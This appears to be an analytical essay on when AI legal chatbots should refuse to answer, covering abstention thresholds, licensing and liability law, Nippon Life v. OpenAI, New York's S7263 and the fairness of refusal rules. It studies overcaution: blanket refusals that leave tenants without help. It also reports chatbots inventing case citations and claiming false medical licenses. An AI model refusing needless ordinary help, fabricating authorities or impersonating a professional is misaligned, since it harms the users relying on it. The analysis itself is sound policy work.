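> I can't tell you whether this defense would succeed. But you may have only a few days to respond to the summons, and if you miss the deadline you could lose even if the landlord made a mistake. Could you look for the deadline on the summons now? Which state are you in, and what day did you receive the summons?

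Suppose the tenant replies that the summons arrived in Florida that day, a Wednesday, and that no legal holiday is coming up. The chatbot checks the current statute and answers:

> Your deadline to respond is next Wednesday, because Florida gives you five days, not counting weekends and legal holidays. A wrong amount in the three-day notice can be a defense. To keep that defense, you must also either pay the rent your landlord claims into the court's registry by Wednesday or file a motion by then, with documents, asking the judge to set the amount. If you do neither, you lose the defense and the landlord can get an immediate judgment. I don't know whether your notice was wrong, or whether the judge would agree with you. Even if you're right, the judge must let the landlord correct the notice, so you may only gain time. A different rule, which courts disagree about, might require thirty days'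 notice if your building has a federally backed mortgage or is in a federal housing program. I'm not your lawyer, and no lawyer has checked this. I suggest calling your local legal aid office today, telling them your deadline is Wednesday, and asking whether they can help before then. If they can't, you could ask the court clerk how to file the motion.

This is a partial abstention because the chatbot still withholds its view of whether the defense will succeed. The reply begins with the deadline, which Miller left out. The third paragraph follows a standard from the Vermont Supreme Court case *Roberts v. Chimileski*. There, a special master (someone appointed to conduct the trial) concluded that a lawyer facing unsettled law should research it reasonably and tell the client the risks. The last paragraph serves the purpose of a non-engagement letter, but adds whom to call and what to do if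 that office declines. A provider would need to fill in the name and number of an office that serves the tenant's county and keep its list of offices up to date.

Telling a tenant "Your deadline is next Wednesday" applies a rule to one person's facts, so some of the workshop experts might call it an opinion. The chatbot could instead say that a Florida tenant who receives a summons on a Wednesday has until the following Wednesday to respond. This gives the tenant the same information, though a frightened tenant might find it less clear.

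A wrong date would be worse than no date, because the tenant would stop checking. If the system can't find the current statute, it should leave the date out and direct the tenant to the deadline on the summons.

A better refusal also raises the threshold below which refusing makes sense. In the earlier example, a bare refusal left a tenant without a lawyer with a 40% chance of a $4,000 mistake, which put the threshold at 60%. If the fuller message halves that chance to 20% (also an invented figure), a refusal costs the tenant $800 on average, and the threshold rises to 80%. The provider could then decline to predict the outcome in more cases without leaving this tenant worse off, but only if it gave the tenant the rest of the message.

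## How licensing and liability rules reward refusal

The rewritten reply would help the Florida tenant far more than "consult a lawyer", but it would expose the provider to more legal risk. If the reply gave the wrong deadline, the tenant could show it to a court. A tenant who got only a refusal would have to argue that the provider owed them an answer, and that argument has little support in American law.

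Two recent lawsuits over health advice are about something ChatGPT told a user. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a pastor alleges that ChatGPT's inaccurate advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, parents blame their daughter's death on a schedule that ChatGPT designed for reducing her anti-seizure medication. If ChatGPT had declined to answer, the plaintiffs might still have suffered a loss, but they would have had much less to sue over.

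### Licensing law and correct answers

In the earlier example, the provider's 99% threshold came from the consequences of errors. Licensing law adds a legal risk that doesn't depend on errors, because a nonlawyer who gives correct legal advice can still be guilty of unauthorized practice, which is a felony in Florida.

Suppose each legal answer costs the provider an average of U in licensing risk, whether the answer is right or wrong. If an error costs E and a refusal costs A, Chow's rule becomes:

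p ≥ 1 − (A − U) ÷ E

When U is greater than A, the threshold is above 100%, so the provider should refuse however confident the system is. In the tenant example, a refusal cost the provider $5, which is also the average cost of a 1-in-2,000 chance of a $10,000 penalty. If the risk were any higher, refusing would cost the provider less than answering, even if its system never made a mistake.

The usual justification for licensing is that it protects clients. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, describes an 1841 case in which the Illinois Supreme Court rejected a brief signed by an unlicensed agent, saying the rule protected the client from "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". Other states were more relaxed, and an 1842 New Hampshire law let every citizen over 21 practice. Later in the century, lawyers began competing with corporations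 that did legal work. Stanford law professor David Engstrom, interviewed in *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use* (Bayles, 2026), accepts that licensing keeps quality up but says it can also prop up lawyers' earnings. The client-protection argument is weakest when the AI's answer is right and the person could not have hired a lawyer anyway.

Courts have applied these rules to software before. In *Janson v. LegalZoom*, a federal court in Missouri let customers proceed with a claim that LegalZoom, an online document service, was practicing law. As Bayles reports, the judge wrote that using a computer program instead of pen and paper "does not change the essence of the transaction". But LegalZoom's employees also checked the documents, so the case doesn't settle how the rules apply when no human is involved.

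A disclaimer is a weak defense under the rules against unlicensed law practice, because a violation depends mainly on what someone did. A nonlawyer who drafts a motion for a tenant has still drafted it, even with "this is not legal advice" at the top.

### Negligence, defective products and misleading claims

In negligence law, a provider is more likely to owe a user a duty of care if its system answers a question than if it refuses, and the same is true of lawyers who advise people rather than turn them away. A disclaimer is more useful here because the user has to show that relying on the answer was reasonable. It is less useful if the provider has also advertised how well its system does on legal exams.

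Under product liability law, a product has a defective design if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. In Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross*, Eran Kahana, a lawyer who specializes in AI, argues for applying this test to AI systems. Kahana's alternative design would refuse whenever a reply would apply the law to a particular person's situation, and users could not override the refusal. It would also record its reasoning and show users what remains unknown, such as which state's law applies. Kahana argues that a manufacturer cannot use a disclaimer to excuse a dangerous design.

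If courts adopted Kahana's proposal in full, refusing would become the standard of reasonable care. The requirement to say what is missing would help the Florida tenant, but the built-in refusal would stop the chatbot from naming the deadline once the tenant had supplied the date. However, courts that compare designs usually consider what users would lose under the safer one. A provider could therefore defend its answers by showing how much harm refusals do, which makes product liability one of the few areas of law where courts could consider that harm. A more basic obstacle to applying product liability is that it mainly covers physical injury and property damage, while most losses from bad legal advice are financial.

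Consumer protection law is the most likely of the four to penalize a refusal, because it prohibits deceptive claims about a service. DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", and in 2024 the Federal Trade Commission accused it of never testing whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000. By the same logic, a service that advertises help with evictions and then declines most eviction questions might be misleading its customers. A disclaimer in small print does little to correct a prominent false claim. But this law applies only to providers that make claims about their service, so a provider can avoid liability for refusing by advertising less.

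State attorneys general are also using these laws against chatbot makers. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and deceived adults (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

So far, people who relied on bad legal answers have paid for many of the errors themselves. Pierga (2026), in *GPT, Esquire*, describes a Missouri appeals court that ordered a self-represented litigant to pay $10,000 for a frivolous appeal that cited invented cases, and a Michigan litigant who was fined $2,900. In January 2026, a federal appeals court declined to sanction another self-represented litigant but said such litigants are still responsible for the accuracy of their filings. Providers may therefore fear being sued more than their actual losses warrant, at least until a court decides a case like Nippon's.

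### *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*

Graciela Dela Torre had carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow, and claimed long-term disability benefits from Nippon Life, her employer's insurer. Her benefits stopped in November 2021, and she sued. In January 2024 she settled and signed away any future claims against Nippon, and the court permanently dismissed the case.

A year later, she asked her lawyer whether the settlement had left out important facts. The lawyer replied that there were no errors and that she could not reopen the case. Nippon alleges that she uploaded this correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether she was being gaslighted, and that ChatGPT's answer was yes. She fired her lawyers and, according to Nippon, used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case. A judge denied the motion in February 2025. By then she had filed a new suit against another insurer, and she later added Nippon to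 it.

Nippon sued OpenAI in a federal court in Chicago on March 4, 2026. National Law Review's *The Case Was Settled, But ChatGPT Thought Otherwise* (2026) reports that Nippon blames ChatGPT for at least 44 filings in its complaint, while Kalish puts the number at more than 60. One filing cited *Carr v. Gateway*, which Nippon said existed only in Dela Torre's papers and "the 'mind' of ChatGPT". Bayles found a real case of that name, but a different court had decided it in a different year, and it was about consumer protection rather than employee benefits.

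Nippon makes three claims:

- **Interference with a contract.** Nippon says OpenAI, through ChatGPT, encouraged Dela Torre to break the settlement.
- **Abuse of process.** It says ChatGPT helped her to flood the court with filings that served no legitimate purpose.
- **Unauthorized practice of law.** It says ChatGPT acted as her lawyer without a license.

Nippon sued OpenAI but not Dela Torre. It wants $300,000 for its losses, $10 million in punitive damages, and an order barring OpenAI from giving Dela Torre legal advice or practicing law in Illinois.

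That order would be a poor remedy for what Nippon says went wrong. On its account, ChatGPT gave Dela Torre a bad answer when the right one was that her lawyer was correct and the settlement was final. The right answer might have saved Nippon the cost of the litigation and Dela Torre a year of effort. A refusal could have left her as suspicious of her lawyer as before. Angela Tripp of the Legal Services Corporation told Bayles that legal aid lawyers spend all day telling people "No, you can't do that", which a chatbot barred from giving legal advice could not say.

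#### The statute Nippon left out

Illinois has two laws on the unauthorized practice of law, and Kalish thinks Nippon pleaded the less obvious one. Nippon's claim relies on the Attorney Act, which dates from the mid-1800s and prohibits unlicensed people from practicing law, rather than the Corporation Practice of Law Prohibition Act of 1917, which bans corporations from providing legal services.

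Nippon's choice of statute matters because OpenAI argues that ChatGPT isn't a person. According to Daily Journal's *ChatGPT on trial*, the core question is whether Nippon can apply a law about unlicensed persons to OpenAI by suing it as the company behind the chatbot. The 1917 act would have let Nippon start with the company. A ruling for OpenAI under the older law might therefore leave open whether a corporation may offer legal advice through a chatbot.

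#### OpenAI's defense

In May 2026, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case. The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026) quotes its argument that ChatGPT "neither has nor uses any degree of legal knowledge or skill". OpenAI also argued that Dela Torre had a right to represent herself and to use ChatGPT as a tool, that users agree not to treat its output as a substitute for professional advice, and that the judge in her own cases was responsible for dealing with bad arguments. It further argued that ChatGPT cannot have the knowledge or intent that the interference and abuse claims require.

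Kalish accuses OpenAI of taking incompatible positions, since the company also praises ChatGPT as a tool that "advances access to justice". The two positions are easier to reconcile than Kalish suggests, because a book of legal forms can help a tenant even though a book has no knowledge of the law. The comparison is less convincing for a system that reads a lawyer's letter and gives an opinion on it.

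Nippon replied that OpenAI is the defendant, not ChatGPT, and that OpenAI is responsible for how it trained its product. Nippon also alleged that OpenAI knew about Dela Torre's chats through its monitoring. To show that an AI system can act with something like intent, Nippon cited OpenAI's own report on agents that hacked another company, in which OpenAI described the agents as "hyperfocused" on their goal. OpenAI answered that persistence isn't enough and that the AI must have desired the outcome.

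Each side can draw support from two February 2026 rulings, although both concerned the confidentiality of AI chats rather than liability for bad advice. A Michigan judge protected a self-represented litigant's ChatGPT materials partly because chatbots are "tools, not persons", which is close to OpenAI's position. A New York judge refused to protect a defendant's chats with Claude because Claude was not his lawyer.

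OpenAI's terms may protect it less than they seem to. Mark McCreary, a lawyer who heads a law firm's AI practice, told Bayles that an October 2025 change banning the use of ChatGPT for legal advice would probably protect OpenAI in future cases. But Nippon never agreed to those terms, and a user's promise not to rely on an answer does not by itself waive the claims of a party the user sues.

That change came in October 2025, as Bayles and Daily Journal report, after many of Dela Torre's filings. National Law Review and Stanford Law School both misdate it to October 2024, before she turned to ChatGPT. Nippon treats the change as evidence that OpenAI knew about the risk and responded with a rule for users instead of a safer product. If courts accept that argument, a provider that adds a warning may create evidence against itself.

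When Kalish wrote about the case on October 9, 2026, the court had not yet decided whether to dismiss it.

### New York's Senate Bill S7263

A New York bill would have let people sue over a chatbot's professional advice, removing much of the doubt about who is liable. State Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced S7263 in April 2025, and a Senate committee approved it 6–0 in February 2026, according to StateScoop's *New York considers bill that would ban chatbots*. The Senate then rewrote the bill in May. The table compares the two versions, using Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* for the original and New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) for the later text.

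| | Original | Amended, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What a chatbot must not do | Give any "substantive response, information, or advice" that would be unlicensed practice if a person gave it | Impersonate a licensed professional in a way that would be unlicensed practice if a person did it |
| Provider's knowledge | Not mentioned | Provider must "knowingly permit" the impersonation |
| Who can sue | Anyone with actual damages | The state attorney general |
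| Money at stake | Actual damages, plus legal fees if the violation was willful | Civil penalties of up to $15,000 a day |
| Telling users they are talking to a chatbot | Required, but no defense | Required, but no defense |

The original bill applied to a "proprietor", meaning any person, business, organization or government body that owned, operated or deployed a chatbot. It exempted developers that only licensed their technology to a proprietor. OpenAI would have been liable for ChatGPT, which it runs itself, but not for an eviction chatbot that a legal aid group built on an OpenAI model. The legal aid group would have been liable for that chatbot. The bill therefore put the most risk on some of the organizations best placed to help tenants. The amended version keeps the exemption for developers but doesn't list government bodies among those who can be liable, which might protect a court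 that runs a chatbot.

Nobody defined "substantive". A chatbot that told a tenant in New York how long tenants generally have to respond to a summons might have been giving general information, which anyone is allowed to give. Perkins Coie expected the line to depend heavily on the facts of each case and warned that providers might restrict or abandon legal chatbots to avoid the risk. A provider that can't tell in advance which answers are lawful has a strong reason to refuse them all, especially since neither version penalizes refusal.

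#### Arguments for and against the bill

In *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*, Gonzalez (2026) bases her case on impersonation. She points out that a person who poses as a doctor and gives harmful advice commits a crime, and argues that chatbots should face the same standard. Some chatbots have given users false medical license numbers. She says the bill would still let chatbots give general information and advice as long as they did not present themselves as licensed professionals.

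Law professor Oliver Roberts, who also runs an AI company, argues in Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) that a chatbot could have violated the original text of New York's bill even while telling users it was not a lawyer. He also objects that the bill borrowed a licensing law written for "natural persons" and asked courts to imagine that the chatbot was one. He expects that providers would respond by switching off legal features, which would hurt people without lawyers most. Roberts preferred a narrow ban on false claims of a license or of human review.

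The Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, similarly warned in its *Memorandum in Opposition* (2026) that the bill could stop a chatbot from summarizing a clause in a lease. It also complained that people could sue without showing actual harm. That complaint is hard to reconcile with the bill, which lets people recover only actual damages. Reason's *This Bill in New York State Would Protect Lawyers From AI Competition* (2026) states the commercial objection in its title.

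The New York State Bar Association's AI committee backed the original bill in *Memorandum in Support* (2026), but worried that covering so many professions at once, including interior design, could discourage legitimate uses of AI. It suggested starting with the professions where health, safety or constitutional rights are most at risk.

The strongest argument for private lawsuits is that they don't depend on an attorney general having the time or will to act. StateScoop quotes Maine's attorney general on their "significant deterrent effect". But the original bill would have deterred good answers along with bad ones, since a user who received no answer could not sue.

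The May amendment adopted much of what the critics wanted. Under the new text, a chatbot could probably explain a tenant's deadline as long as it did not pose as a lawyer. Saying "I'm not your lawyer" would help a provider because it is evidence against impersonation, but disclosing only that the system is a chatbot is no defense. The amended bill also protects a provider whose user deliberately gets around its terms of service or safeguards.

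#### Where the bill stands

The bill has not become law. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) records that the Senate sent it to the Rules Committee on June 5, 2026, and lists no floor vote. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S7263A* (2025) shows it still there in November. New York's legislative session ends with the year, so unless the legislature passes the bill before then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

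S7263 is easily confused with two other New York measures. In October 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law against unsafe features in companion chatbots that talk to children, which is unrelated to legal advice. In November she vetoed a bill that would have made AI providers warn users that answers may be inaccurate. Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, reports that the governor thought the bill too broad and possibly unconstitutional because it would also have covered art and other content that isn't meant to be factual. For now, New York has neither S7263's ban on substantive advice nor the general accuracy warning.

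### Rules that make answering safer

Texas took the opposite approach to New York's original bill. In 1999 a federal judge ruled that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that helped people fill in legal forms, was practicing law without a license. Within months, the Texas legislature changed the law so that books, forms, software and similar products do not count as the practice of law if they "clearly and conspicuously" state that they are not a substitute for a lawyer's advice. An appeals court then threw out the ruling.

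In Texas, therefore, a disclaimer can make a product lawful. A provider could give a tenant a deadline with a disclaimer instead of refusing to answer. But the legislature was thinking of form-filling programs, and a court might decide that a chatbot discussing one tenant's summons is offering a service rather than a product. The exemption also protects the provider only from licensing law. A tenant harmed by a wrong deadline could still try to sue for negligence, though the disclaimer would make that harder.

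Utah relies on supervision. In 2020 its Supreme Court opened a "regulatory sandbox", where approved companies can offer legal services that would otherwise break the rules, including services provided by nonlawyers or software, while reporting data on harm to consumers. An approved provider doesn't have to guess whether an answer is allowed, and the regulator can stop it if too many people are harmed. The court designed the program as a pilot and later extended it to 2027, so a company that builds a service around it can't be sure what rules will apply afterward.

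Arizona has allowed people who aren't lawyers to own law firms since 2021. Lawyers must still give the advice, so the change does little to protect a company whose chatbot answers without a lawyer. But it could make deferral cheaper, since a technology company could own the firm whose lawyers take the questions its chatbot declines.

A constitutional right to give advice would go further than any of these programs. Upsolve, a nonprofit, wanted to train volunteers without law degrees to help New Yorkers answer debt collection lawsuits on a state form made up largely of checkboxes. New York's licensing rules barred this, so Upsolve sued in 2022, arguing that its advice was protected speech. A federal judge agreed and temporarily blocked the state from enforcing the rules against Upsolve.

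In September 2025, an appeals court set that order aside. It accepted that the rules restricted Upsolve's speech but found that they did not target particular messages, so the state had to meet a less demanding test than the judge had applied. The court sent the case back for the judge to apply that test, leaving Upsolve without the order's protection in the meantime.

Even a final win for Upsolve might not help a chatbot provider much. Its trained volunteers would give free advice about a single form and be told to send harder cases elsewhere. A court could protect them and still allow a state to restrict a commercial system that answers questions on every area of law. The case is more useful as a model for a narrow service, because a chatbot limited to one form, with advice that lawyers had checked beforehand, would be much easier to defend than one that will discuss anything.

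### Provider policies and model behavior

OpenAI's usage policy, updated on October 29, 2025, bars people from using the company's services for "tailored advice that requires a license", such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Reports soon spread that ChatGPT would no longer answer legal questions. Karan Singhal, who led OpenAI's health work, denied this and wrote that "model behavior remains unchanged".

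Before October 2025, OpenAI's policies already prohibited tailored legal advice without review by a qualified professional, although Daily Journal writes that no such restriction existed then. The 2025 version combined several separate policies into one list.

If Singhal was right, the policy told users not to rely on ChatGPT's answers but did not make it refuse more often. A tenant is better off with an answer than without one if it is likely enough to be right, but under the policy the tenant bears the loss if it is wrong. OpenAI keeps the customer and gets some of the legal protection that refusing would provide.

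Anthropic's usage policy, as of September 2025, treats legal advice as a high-risk use. A business that uses Claude to advise consumers must have a qualified professional review the advice before it goes out and disclose that it used AI. By contrast, Anthropic's guidance for the model, published in January 2026, compares Claude to a friend with a lawyer's knowledge, who gives people real information about their situation instead of cautious advice "driven by fear of liability".

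Both companies' policies depend on the type of advice and on whether a professional is involved. Neither includes a confidence threshold, so the same rule covers a correct answer and a wild guess.

A company's written policy is also poor evidence of how often its models refuse. Escher and colleagues measured behavior directly when they compared two Anthropic models, but nobody has published a similar before-and-after test of OpenAI's October 2025 change. The Reddit posts that Owens and colleagues collected can't substitute for one, because the study's last period began nine months before the change and ended three months after it. A better test would put the same legal questions to the same model before and after a policy change and count both the refusals and the correct answers lost.

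Anthropic's rule for businesses is awkward for legal aid groups. If one built an eviction chatbot on Claude, a qualified professional would have to check each piece of advice before the tenant saw it. This deferral is safer for the tenant if someone can do the check within five days. But a tenant who asked Claude the same question directly could get an answer at once, with no lawyer involved.

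## Comparing rules for a fair refusal policy

Licensing and liability rules affect how often a provider's system refuses, but they mostly leave the provider to decide which users go without an answer. The provider could use any of five rules to make that decision.

| Rule | What it equalizes | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | The confidence the system needs before it answers | Equal access, if the system is less confident about some groups' questions |
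| Equal coverage | The share of each group's questions that the system answers | Equal accuracy |
| Equal accuracy | The error rate on the answers each group receives | Answers for groups whose questions the system finds harder |
| Thresholds set by stakes and fallback | The test for answering, which is whether an answer should leave this user better off than a refusal | Equal coverage, equal accuracy and some privacy |
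| Provider pays for deferral | What follows an abstention, because a human deals with every question the system declines | Low prices, and perhaps the service itself |

### One threshold for everyone

Suppose a housing chatbot receives 1,000 questions. Apartment tenants who can afford a lawyer (group A) ask 800 of them, and mobile home residents who can't (group B) ask 200. The system is less confident about mobile home law, so with a single confidence threshold it answers 75% of group A's questions but only 50% of group B's. In each group, 4% of the answers are wrong. As in the earlier tenant example, an error costs the user $4,000, and a refusal costs $300 for a user who can afford a lawyer and $1,600 for one who can't. All these figures are invented.

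The last column of the table shows what happens if the provider then raises group B's coverage to 75% and if 80% of the extra answers are right.

| | Group A | Group B, one threshold | Group B, equal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 800 | 200 | 200 |
| Answers | 600 | 100 | 150 |
| Wrong answers | 24 (4%) | 4 (4%) | 14 (9.3%) |
| Refusals | 200 | 100 | 50 |
| Cost of refusals | $60,000 | $160,000 | $80,000 |
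| Cost of errors | $96,000 | $16,000 | $56,000 |
| Average cost per question | $195 | $880 | $680 |

With one threshold, group B makes up 20% of users and bears 73% of the cost of refusals. A provider that looked only at error rates would see 4% for both groups and think the policy was fair.

With a single threshold, the provider needs no information about its users, and nobody can accuse it of setting different standards for different people. But the burden tends to fall on small groups, because a model has fewer examples of them to learn from. In *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, O'Neill and Costello (2026) sorted the people in a standard income dataset into sets with identical recorded characteristics. They found that 37% of non-white people were in sets of 25 or fewer, compared with 9% of white people.

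### Equal coverage

Raising group B's coverage to 75% gives 50 more people an answer. This avoids $80,000 in refusal costs and adds $40,000 in error costs, so the group gains $40,000 overall. Forty of the 50 get a correct answer and save $1,600 each, but the other ten get a wrong one and are each $2,400 worse off than if the system had refused.

Whether equal coverage helps depends on what people would do after a refusal, which is not part of the rule. If group B could also get a lawyer for $300, the 50 extra answers would save $15,000 and still cost $40,000. The rule also includes no justification for stopping at 75%. For people without a lawyer, extra answers do more good than harm as long as more than 60% of them are right. Accuracy could fall to that level before or after the two groups' coverage is equal.

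A provider could also satisfy the rule by cutting group A's coverage to 50%. This would add $60,000 in refusal costs for group A and would not help group B. The $60,000 does not account for any errors that the extra refusals would prevent.

Schreuder and Chzhen (2021), in *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, worked out the mathematics of a classifier that abstains at a rate its operator sets for each group and, among the cases it decides, gives every group favorable decisions at the same rate. They assume the operator can handle the undecided cases accurately and fairly, which is true of a good deferral but not of a refusal.

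In *Knowing When to Defer*, Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) show how uneven abstention can be when nobody sets a rate for each group. They tested three models that predict whether a student will get the next mathematics question right, using about 149,000 responses from 1,493 students on the Eedi learning platform. They ran each prediction 100 times with random parts of the network switched off, then passed the 20% with the most variable results to a teacher. Accuracy on the rest rose by 2.3 to 3.0 percentage points.

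| Students | Share of predictions passed to a teacher |
|---|---|
| By gender (female, male, unspecified) | 19–22% |
| By ability, in four groups | 16–23% |
| School years 5–8 | 15–18% |
| School years 9–11 | 22–29% |

Abstention rates were almost equal by gender and lowest for the weakest students, but they rose with age. Mitton and colleagues think this is probably because older students get harder questions, so they don't consider it unfair, though they note that equal rates would require a separate threshold for each age group. Their explanation is open to doubt, because they also report that on a related measure the models were less uncertain about harder questions, where they could confidently predict failure. To tell whether the gap comes from the questions or from how the models treat older students, researchers would need to compare older and younger students on equally hard questions.

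Sargeant and colleagues list group thresholds among the less discriminatory alternatives to a single threshold, but thresholds based on race raise the direct discrimination problem described earlier. The provider would also have to know each user's race, and guessing it from names or writing style would introduce new errors. Setting thresholds by legal topic avoids most of these problems. A chatbot can ask whether someone rents an apartment or a mobile home lot, which it needs to know anyway to find the right law. But if a model refuses Black users more often within the same topic, topic thresholds can't correct that, and the provider would have to fix the model itself.

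### Equal accuracy

In the example, a single threshold already satisfies the equal accuracy rule, because both groups have an error rate of 4%. Equal coverage violates that rule by raising group B's error rate to 9.3%. The provider would have to refuse the same 50 people again to bring that rate back down.

Holding every group to the same error limit can greatly reduce coverage, the share of questions a model answers. Salem and colleagues tested this on easy, medium and hard science questions, with a limit of 10%. For Qwen3-4B, a single threshold gave 84.9% coverage and an average error rate of 7.0%. Separate thresholds cut coverage to 47.8% and the error rate to 1.8%, far below the limit. About 11 percentage points of the lost coverage came from a statistical correction for checking several groups at once. Most of the rest came from the cautious way the method sets each threshold. For the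 weakest model, Gemma-3-4B, coverage fell from 29.4% to 8.4%.

Qwen3-4B's results amount to about 50 fewer errors and 370 fewer answers per 1,000 questions. At the prices in the housing example, the avoided errors are worth about $200,000. The extra refusals would cost $111,000 if everyone could afford a lawyer, leaving a net gain of about $90,000. If nobody could, they would cost $592,000, and the same rule would produce a net loss of about $390,000.

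Another way to pursue equal accuracy is to abstain when a prediction looks unfair, as well as when it is uncertain. Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, built a system called IFAC that does this in three steps:

1. It checks whether the person belongs to a subgroup for which the model's predictions differ sharply by race or sex, such as Black women in their thirties who work in management.
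2. If so, it compares the person with the ten most similar people in a reference group, such as white men, and the ten most similar people outside it. A large gap between their outcomes marks the prediction as unfair.
3. It keeps predictions that are fair and confident, and abstains on those that are fair but uncertain. It also abstains on those that are unfair but confident. If a prediction is both unfair and uncertain, the system reverses it.

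They tested IFAC on predicting high or low incomes and on predicting whether criminal defendants in Wisconsin would reoffend. They set both IFAC and an ordinary abstaining system a target of deciding 80% of cases. The table shows the income results for one of the three types of model they tested. The last column is the difference between the highest and lowest rates, across groups, at which high earners were wrongly predicted to have low incomes.

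| System | Accuracy on decided cases | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Decides every case | 78% | Under 40 points |
| Abstains when uncertain | 83% | 40 points |
| IFAC | 80% | 20 points |

Ordinary abstention widened the gap because it reduced these errors only for white men and increased them for other groups. IFAC halved the gap but lost three of the five points of accuracy that ordinary abstention had gained. In the reoffending test, IFAC was as accurate as ordinary abstention, but it narrowed the gaps by less until the researchers made its unfairness test more sensitive.

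IFAC equalizes errors between groups among the people it decides about, but it can still abstain more often for one group than another. It also gives a reviewer the reason for each abstention. In one example, it flagged low-income predictions for two Black women in management. It compared the first woman with white men, many of whom had more education and worked longer hours, so a reviewer might keep the prediction. The white men it compared with the second woman had the same education and hours as she did, so a reviewer might overturn it. When a chatbot refuses, no reviewer makes that distinction, and unlike an income prediction, legal advice rarely has an opposite that the system could give instead.

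O'Neill and Costello take a third approach, in which the system abstains when the evidence contradicts both possible predictions. If exactly half of 100 people with identical records have high incomes, predicting "high" or "low" for all of them would be wrong for 50. This method doesn't automatically disadvantage small groups, because it also uses evidence from the larger groups they belong to. But it abstained on 50.4% of people in the income dataset, 11.3% in a bank marketing dataset and 9.6% in a dataset of criminal defendants. In the income data, the people it abstained on belonged to 63 sets averaging about 360 people each, so the burden moved from small groups to large, mixed ones.

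When the method made a prediction, it was more accurate than the three comparison models. However, the comparison favored the method because it learned from every case in the test, while the others learned from only 80% of them. Accuracy still varied by race and sex in the defendant data, from 75.9% to 84.6%.

O'Neill and Costello suggest treating such an abstention as a sign that the data are missing a necessary detail. If tenants who describe their notices in the same way often get different results in court, a chatbot should ask what else differs before it refuses them all.

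Abstention may also be the wrong tool for fairness. In *FairlyUncertain*, methods that never abstained scored best on five of the six fairness measures.

### Thresholds set by stakes and fallback

Applying Chow's rule to each group's own costs gives the same thresholds as in the tenant example, 92.5% for group A and 60% for group B. Group B would get the 50 extra answers because those answers are better than what its members would manage alone.

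The lower threshold would give people without lawyers worse answers, here with an error rate of 9.3% instead of 4%. A provider allowed to give weaker answers on mobile home law might also lose interest in improving them. The lower threshold is easier to defend if it is temporary and the provider reports the gap in error rates and works to close it.

The Legal Technology Advisory Committee's *Outline of Issues* (2026) similarly treats a difference in performance between groups as a defect in the design, not a characteristic of the users. A Colorado courts subcommittee on AI and self-represented litigants drafted it in February 2026 as a basis for discussion, not as a set of adopted rules. It ranks justice, meaning closing the gap in access to legal help, first among possible principles, followed by integrity, informed choice, equality, transparency and privacy. It argues that putting the courts'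 integrity first would tend to protect courts at the expense of the people they serve.

The outline also calls for stricter accuracy and oversight in high-consequence matters such as family law and immigration. A stricter threshold alone would mostly produce more refusals for people with no other source of help. But the outline requires a system that can't help to connect the person with legal aid, a court self-help center or another human, and states that "a disclaimer is not an effective referral." Lawyers would also check a larger sample of answers about evictions, which improves high-stakes answers without withholding them.

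Asking users about their finances is intrusive, and the outline treats privacy as close to an absolute limit in housing cases. A chatbot could ask a narrower question, such as "Could you get advice from a lawyer before your deadline?" A yes or no would reveal less than an income figure, and the provider wouldn't need to store it. Someone might answer no just to get a reply, but they would be choosing to take the risk.

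The provider needs a default for users who don't say whether they have a lawyer. At 80% confidence, refusing a user who has no lawyer costs that user an extra $800, while answering a user who has one costs an extra $500. The chatbot should therefore answer by default if more than about 38% of its users have no lawyer. Among tenants facing eviction, the share is probably much higher.

A provider could show the answer with a warning instead of refusing, as Sargeant and colleagues propose for lenders and judges. Users know whether they can afford a lawyer, so each could decide whether to rely on an answer that is 80% likely to be right. This works only if the stated confidence is accurate for each group.

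Even trained readers may not heed warnings. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a commercial risk score at sentencing as long as it came with five written warnings. Sargeant and colleagues cite criticism that the warnings were unlikely to make judges more skeptical, because judges have limited ability to evaluate such tools and tend to stay close to a number they have seen. A warning that tells the tenant what to do, such as to compare the date with the one on the summons, would probably work better. The Colorado outline also calls for task-specific warnings instead of general disclaimers.

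### When the provider pays for deferral

The remaining rule makes the provider pay a lawyer to handle every question its system declines. At $300 per question, the 300 abstentions in the housing example would cost the provider $90,000 instead of costing users $220,000. The provider wouldn't need to ask who could afford a lawyer, because everyone would have the same fallback.

This rule could backfire if it made abstentions expensive for the provider while errors stayed cheap. If an abstention cost the provider $300 and an error $500, its threshold would fall from 99% to 40%, and the system would start giving some answers that were more likely wrong than right. If the provider also had to pay the $4,000 an error costs the user, its threshold would be 93.3%, which is best for the provider and its users together when a lawyer's help costs $300.

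Once group B has access to a lawyer, the argument for giving it less certain answers no longer holds, because at 80% confidence, asking the lawyer costs less on average than relying on the answer. Anyone who objects to a lower standard for people without lawyers therefore has a good reason to support paying for lawyers to take the questions the system defers.

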